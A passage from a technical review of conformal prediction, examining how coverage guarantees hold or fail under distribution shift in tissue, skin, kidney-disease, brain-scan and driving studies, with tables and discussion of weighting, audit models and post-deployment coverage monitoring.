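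A study could avoid the problem by using one score per patient, like the one score per scene for depth maps. With 85 patients, the minimum that the cuff standard normally requires, the margin for a 90% target would be the 78th smallest score. The interval would be wider than ±13 mmHg, and a doctor could compare its width with the error that would change a treatment.

Glucose monitors have an advantage over road cameras for forecasting, because no one has to label the data. If a system predicts a patient's glucose level half an hour ahead, the sensor reports a value half an hour later, which adaptive conformal inference could use to correct the intervals. With a reading every five minutes, ten days provide 2,880 predictions. If the half-hour delay is ignored, the bound for a 90% coverage target and a step size of 0.005 guarantees a miss rate between about 3.7% and 16.3% over that period.

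The correction would make the intervals cover the sensor's readings rather than the patient's blood glucose, so any sensor error would remain. If the intervals missed the true value mainly when glucose was falling fast, a patient could also get no warning of dangerously low levels, even though 90% of all intervals were correct. A one-sided alarm calibrated only on such episodes, like the collision alarm of Luo and colleagues, would address this risk more directly.

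### Whether the output helps clinicians

A coverage guarantee applies to the software's output, and a clinician still has to decide what to do with that output. If a prediction set contains both "benign" and "malignant", it is certain to include the right answer, but the clinician learns nothing from it. A smaller set may help, or it may discourage the clinician from considering a diagnosis it omits.

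Warnings can have a similar effect. In the breast images, about a fifth of distant errors had no warning on average. A reviewer who used to check the whole image might start checking only the marked areas and find fewer of these unmarked errors. The time saved on most images could still be worth the additional missed errors, but we can't calculate either from coverage.

A reader study would settle such questions by having clinicians work on the same cases with and without the system. No reader study was found for any of the outputs described above. Paul and colleagues list review time and the rate at which reviewers correct errors as outcomes for future work. It would also be useful to test uncalibrated warnings of the same total area, because any warning might make reviewers look more carefully, even if its size carries no guarantee.

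The studies of outlines, warnings and knee scans were retrospective. They used images collected earlier for other purposes, and no diagnosis or treatment depended on the results. The experiments can show how often an outline contains a lesion, but not whether a radiologist would trust a doubled outline, order an unnecessary biopsy because of it or find a tumour sooner. They also do not show how long a calibrated threshold stays valid in a hospital. On an outside set of skin images, for example, Paul and colleagues' original thresholds exceeded their error limits until the researchers recalibrated them.

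## Measured coverage after conditions change

Paul and colleagues ran two tests on outside skin images. Only the test that kept the original thresholds measured how the guarantee fails. The other recalibrated the thresholds on a labelled sample of the new images and confirmed that conformal prediction then works on them, which the ranking proof already implies. Other studies apply a correction, such as weights, and measure how much coverage it restores. Researchers call all of these experiments tests under distribution shift, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing which data were used for calibration.

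### Tissue images from other clinics

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) did not recalibrate after conditions changed. They used 50 annotated microscope slides of tissue from five clinics in the CAMELYON17 dataset. They cut the slides into patches of 256 by 256 pixels and trained networks on patches from three of the clinics to separate tumour from healthy tissue. They calibrated on 1,000 patches from the same three clinics. The results are averages over five networks, with ten calibration samples for each.

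Coverage met the target on new patches from the original clinics but fell below it on patches from the other two. The paper plots the shortfall as a curve but gives no percentages. On the original clinics, the networks were about 97.6% accurate, so most sets needed only one label to reach a high target. A one-label set contains the true label only when the network's prediction is correct, so new high-confidence mistakes reduce coverage.

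In a second test, Mehrtens and colleagues resampled the original test patches to change only the share of tumours, and coverage missed its target again. For example, if a threshold covers 99% of healthy patches and 93% of tumour patches, total coverage is 98% when one patch in six shows a tumour and 96% when half do. The miss rate doubles from 2% to 4%, although the appearance of each class hasn't changed.

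On HAM10K, a skin-lesion dataset with seven classes, conformal prediction calibrated on 500 images met its overall coverage target. But harmless moles (nevi) had more coverage than requested, and every other class, including melanoma, had less. A specialist clinic that sees a higher proportion of melanomas than the calibration set contains might therefore get lower overall coverage.

A change in the mix of subgroups can also make conformal prediction miss its coverage target. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes a classification test with 26 subgroups, a 95% coverage target and 100 test mixtures. Standard conformal prediction missed the target in a significant number of the mixtures, while a method that adapts to the mixture without knowing the subgroups met it in most.

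Mehrtens and colleagues advise checking the class frequencies as well as the images. If a hospital's records show how common each disease is, its team can resample or weight the calibration set to match. If the images differ too, they recommend a new calibration set for each clinic. In their experiment, 1,000 patches from the two new clinics restored coverage. Those patches were a subset of the new clinics' images, so the calibration and test data may have shared slides. Coverage on a new slide could therefore be lower.

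They also ask whether such labels would be better used to improve the classifier. Restored coverage does not make the sets useful, especially with two classes. In their example, a classifier can reach 90% coverage by giving the correct single label to 80% of patients, the wrong one to 10% and both labels to the other 10%. It can also reach 90% by giving both labels to 90% of patients and only the wrong label to the other 10%.

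### Kidney-disease risk at a second hospital

The largest measured fall in coverage comes from tabular data, not images. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease from laboratory values and medical history. The data came from 400 patients at a hospital in India, 60 of whom formed the calibration set. The models then classified 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, using the same thresholds and a 90% coverage target.

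| Model | Coverage, original hospital | Coverage, Boston | Empty sets, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 0% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 20% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 96.7% | 22.7% | 53% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 6% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 1% |

Logistic regression gave each of the 97 Boston patients exactly one label, and it was right for 23 of them. Labelling every patient as ill would have scored the same, because 23 had the disease. No model gave any Boston patient both labels. XGBoost returned an empty set for more than half of the patients, which at least shows that something is wrong. The other four models returned empty sets for a minority of patients at most, so someone who took a single label as a sign of certainty would have had no other warning from them.

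A likely cause of the drop in coverage to 21% is that the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs. Eniolade filled these with typical values from the Indian data, and the models ranked patients on the resulting records little better than chance. The share of patients with the disease also fell, from 62.5% to 23.7%, but this cannot explain the drop. At the original hospital, the random forest's prediction sets left out the true class for only two of 61 test patients. Even if both were healthy, coverage among the 23 or so healthy patients was still 91%, so no mix of the two classes could bring overall coverage that low.

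Eniolade calls the experiment a stress test, not a validation, and it is a poor guide to how far coverage would fall in an ordinary transfer between hospitals. It does show that coverage can fall by 70 percentage points or more while the prediction sets stay as small as before. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022) describes a related pattern in image classification, where the conformal methods with the smallest sets tend to lose the most coverage under the same shift.

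Eniolade attributes logistic regression's 80.3% coverage at the original hospital to its poor probabilities, but the ranking proof holds for any probabilities, so the result needs another explanation. With 60 calibration and 61 test patients, coverage this low or lower occurs by chance about 6% of the time.

### Driving tests with the old calibration

Most coverage figures for boxes on road images come from recalibrated margins. Timans and colleagues calibrated on images from each driving data set, and Ries and colleagues did the same on CODA. Taylor and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of weather. In their cruise-control study, Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky kept the old calibration at night and in heavy rain, but they reported no coverage percentages for those conditions. None of these results shows how far box coverage falls in a new city or in fog if the margins stay unchanged.

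The closest test of a detector measured the quality of its probabilities instead of conformal coverage. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested 3D detection on artificially corrupted sensor data, where the probabilities from standard calibration became almost as unreliable as those of the uncalibrated detector. A version that also accounts for how familiar each object looks did better. In a separate experiment, they trained and calibrated on nuScenes scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore. The same version's estimates of box position and size stayed reliable there, which the researchers attribute to geometry that changes little between cities.

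Two further studies kept the old calibration but concern the predicted motion of road users, not their detection. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a simple rule that every road user keeps its present speed and direction for six seconds. The 90th-percentile prediction error differed by only 0.2 m between Boston and Singapore (23.9 against 23.7 m), so a margin from one city would give almost the same coverage in the other. But the rule uses recorded positions rather than camera images, so unfamiliar streets and weather cannot cause image-recognition errors.

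*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of coverage on traffic faster than the calibration data. The researchers calibrated a motion predictor on nuScenes road users moving at less than 5 m/s, with a 90% target. Coverage was 89.7% on other slow road users and 99.8% on fast ones. The researchers conclude that coverage holds or rises when speed changes, but they tested only the change from slow to fast. The higher coverage means that the predictor's scores were lower for fast traffic, so a margin calibrated on fast traffic would probably be too narrow for slow traffic.

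The same paper justifies the test by stating that the guarantee requires exchangeability but not identical distributions. This is wrong, because exchangeable examples always have the same distribution. The paper also reports a test on five held-out scenes, but it used half of each scene for calibration, so the average coverage of 90.9% was measured after recalibration.

Weighting compares how common an input is before and after a change, so it requires both sets of inputs to have the same form. Inputs from a new camera may not meet this requirement. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) points out that most methods for distribution shift assume the form stays the same. It uses paired recordings from the old and new sensors to address the case where the labels belong to the old sensor's data but the guarantee has to hold for the new sensor.

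Moving from a simulator to the real world may also change the sensor data. Dixit and colleagues' walking robot was safe in most real rooms when it used a margin calibrated in simulation. But safety over a whole run is easier to achieve than correct bounding boxes from every position, since a robot can misjudge a chair it never approaches and still complete the run safely.

### What weighting recovered on brain scans

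Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026), in *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*, applied weights to intervals for brain tumour volume. They calibrated on 66 MRI scans and tested on 73 from other institutions. The weights came from the probabilities of a classifier trained to tell the two groups of scans apart. The table gives coverage, against a 90% target, for three parts of the tumour: dead tissue at the core, surrounding swelling and the part that takes up contrast agent.

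| Method | Core | Swelling | Contrast-enhancing part | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 84.9% | 78.1% | 97.3% | 10.8 ml |
| Weights, same margin on both sides | 90.4% | 86.3% | 100% | 9.7 ml |
| Weights, separate lower and upper margins | 87.7% | 84.9% | 89.0% | 6.7 ml |
| Separate margins, widened where the network tends to err | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 8.5 ml |

Weighting appears to have raised coverage of the swelling by eight percentage points while narrowing the intervals, which is hard to explain. Under the paper's formulas, the methods in the first two rows add a margin to each end of the same predicted range. A smaller margin gives an interval inside the old one, so it can't contain the true value more often. The weighted margin varies slightly between patients, but only because it depends on the new scan's own weight, and the paper does not discuss whether this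 could account for the difference.

The samples are also small. The eight points correspond to six patients, and with 73 test scans, a measured 90.4% is compatible with true coverage from 81% to 96%. Alijani and colleagues used a single split of the data and say that repeated splits would be needed to compare the last two methods. The weights add uncertainty because the classifier had 256 numbers per scan but only 139 scans to learn from. Without strong regularisation, it could separate the two groups by accidental differences and give a few scans extreme weights. The paper doesn't report an effective sample size, which would show whether this happened.

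The widened version also did well on 100 synthetic CT scans of the liver, kidneys and spleen, with coverage of 90% or 91% for each organ. With weights and the same margin on both sides, coverage ranged from 84% for the spleen to 98% for the liver. The experiment did not include a method without weights, so it can't show how much coverage the weights recovered.

### A few new labels and an audit model

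Zhou and colleagues also tested audited conformal prediction on CAMELYON17. The old classifier was trained on images from one hospital, and in the new conditions 10% of images came from another. Every method compared received labels from the new mixture, so total coverage was close to 90% for all of them, and the experiment measured how the misses were distributed.

The researchers judged how reliable the old classifier was on an image by finding the 50 most similar images in a separate labelled set and counting how many it had classified correctly. The table shows results with 1,000 new labels. In the least reliable group, the classifier was right on at most a third of the 50 similar images.

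| Method | Coverage, all images | Coverage, least reliable images | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 90.0% | 22.2% | 1.04 |
| Audit model corrects the probabilities | 90.0% | 87.0% | 1.03 |
| Audit model forms several overlapping groups | 90.1% | 86.1% | 1.07 |
| Retrained classifier | 90.2% | 89.3% | 1.20 |

Correcting the probabilities shifted coverage to the images that had too little, without enlarging the average prediction set. A simpler version, which calibrated two groups separately, covered only 74.8% of the least reliable images. With 200 labels instead of 1,000, the version in the second row covered 63.6% of them, because the audit model had too little data to learn from. Standard conformal prediction did not improve with more data, and still covered only 24.1% of these images with 2,000 labels.

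The retrained classifier covered more of the least reliable images than the corrected probabilities did at every sample size, but its prediction sets were larger on average. With 200 labels, it covered 85.8% of these images and averaged 1.39 labels per set, compared with 1.07 for the corrected probabilities.

The audit has greater drawbacks when there are more classes. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and severely reduced the contrast of 10% of the images. With 1,000 labels, correcting the probabilities raised coverage of the least reliable images from 45.1% to 86.4%, but the average prediction set grew from 1.9 to 3.7 classes.

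### Generated scenes and robust margins

Rahaman and colleagues compared an old margin with corrected ones in a simulator, again for predicted motion rather than perception. A car drives along a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, and where those agents are heading shifts a little more in each of ten test environments. The researchers trained their generative model on five of these environments and held out the other five. The target was 90%, both for coverage and for trips without a safety violation.

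When the car planned its whole path at the start, the old margin led to frequent safety violations. Margins from generated data also led to violations if they did not account for the difference between generated and real errors. When they did, coverage met the target in all ten environments and safety was almost perfect. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage had fallen, so a low collision count does not prove that the margins are still valid.

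The shifts were gradual, and four of the five unseen environments lay between ones the model had trained on. The allowance relied on some data from the test environments. Speed is also a limit, because generating 500 to 1,000 samples and planning a path took up to half a second, while the simulated car moves in steps of an eighth of a second.

### Coverage as an alarm

A team can also monitor coverage after deployment by labeling a sample of recent cases, counting the misses and investigating if there are too many. With a 90% target and 100 newly labeled cases per check, an alarm set at 16 misses would go off by chance in 4% of checks, or about twice a year if the team checks weekly. It would detect a fall to 80% coverage 87% of the time, but a fall to 85% only 43% of the time. With a 99% target, the team would need roughly 1,000 labels to detect a doubled miss rate about as reliably as the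 fall from 90% to 80%.

These figures assume independent cases, but 100 frames from one foggy drive provide little more information than one frame. The labelled cases must also be typical. For example, a hospital that mainly biopsies suspicious lesions will seldom learn about the tumours its system wrongly cleared.

Average coverage can meet its target even when coverage for one group is far too low. In Zhou and colleagues' tissue experiment, standard conformal prediction missed the true label for most of the least reliable images. The coverage figures imply that these images made up at most about 3% of the total. A random sample of 100 would contain about three of them, and two extra misses would go unnoticed among the ten the team already expects. Collecting 100 images from that group would require labeling about 3,000 randomly chosen images.

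Overall coverage can also stay high when gains in one group offset losses in another. In the nuScenes speed test, fast traffic had 99.8% coverage. Given the mix of slow and fast road users in those data, coverage of slow ones could fall to about 87% before overall coverage dropped below 90%. Monitoring each important group separately would reveal such losses, but each group then needs its own labels.

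### Detecting a shift without labels

Some warning signs of lost coverage don't require labels. Prediction set size is the easiest to monitor, but in the kidney study most sets still held one label when coverage had collapsed. A classifier trained to separate old inputs from new ones is more sensitive. Alijani and colleagues trained one to compute their weights, and when given one scan from each group, it ranked them correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Beemelmanns and colleagues instead measure how unfamiliar each input looks, which works on single objects without a batch of new data.

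Both approaches detect changes in the inputs, which may or may not affect coverage. A classifier could probably tell Boston from Singapore by the buildings, yet the motion errors in the two cities were nearly the same. Conversely, a camera knocked slightly out of position may produce ordinary-looking images that lead to wrong distance estimates, and neither approach would detect the problem.

Unlabelled data can also be used to adjust the threshold directly, as *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* proposes. The paper acknowledges that no such method can guarantee coverage on new data in general, so it evaluates its method by how much of the lost coverage it recovers. A label-free detector is therefore most useful for deciding when and where to collect labels, such as by sending the least familiar images to an annotator first.
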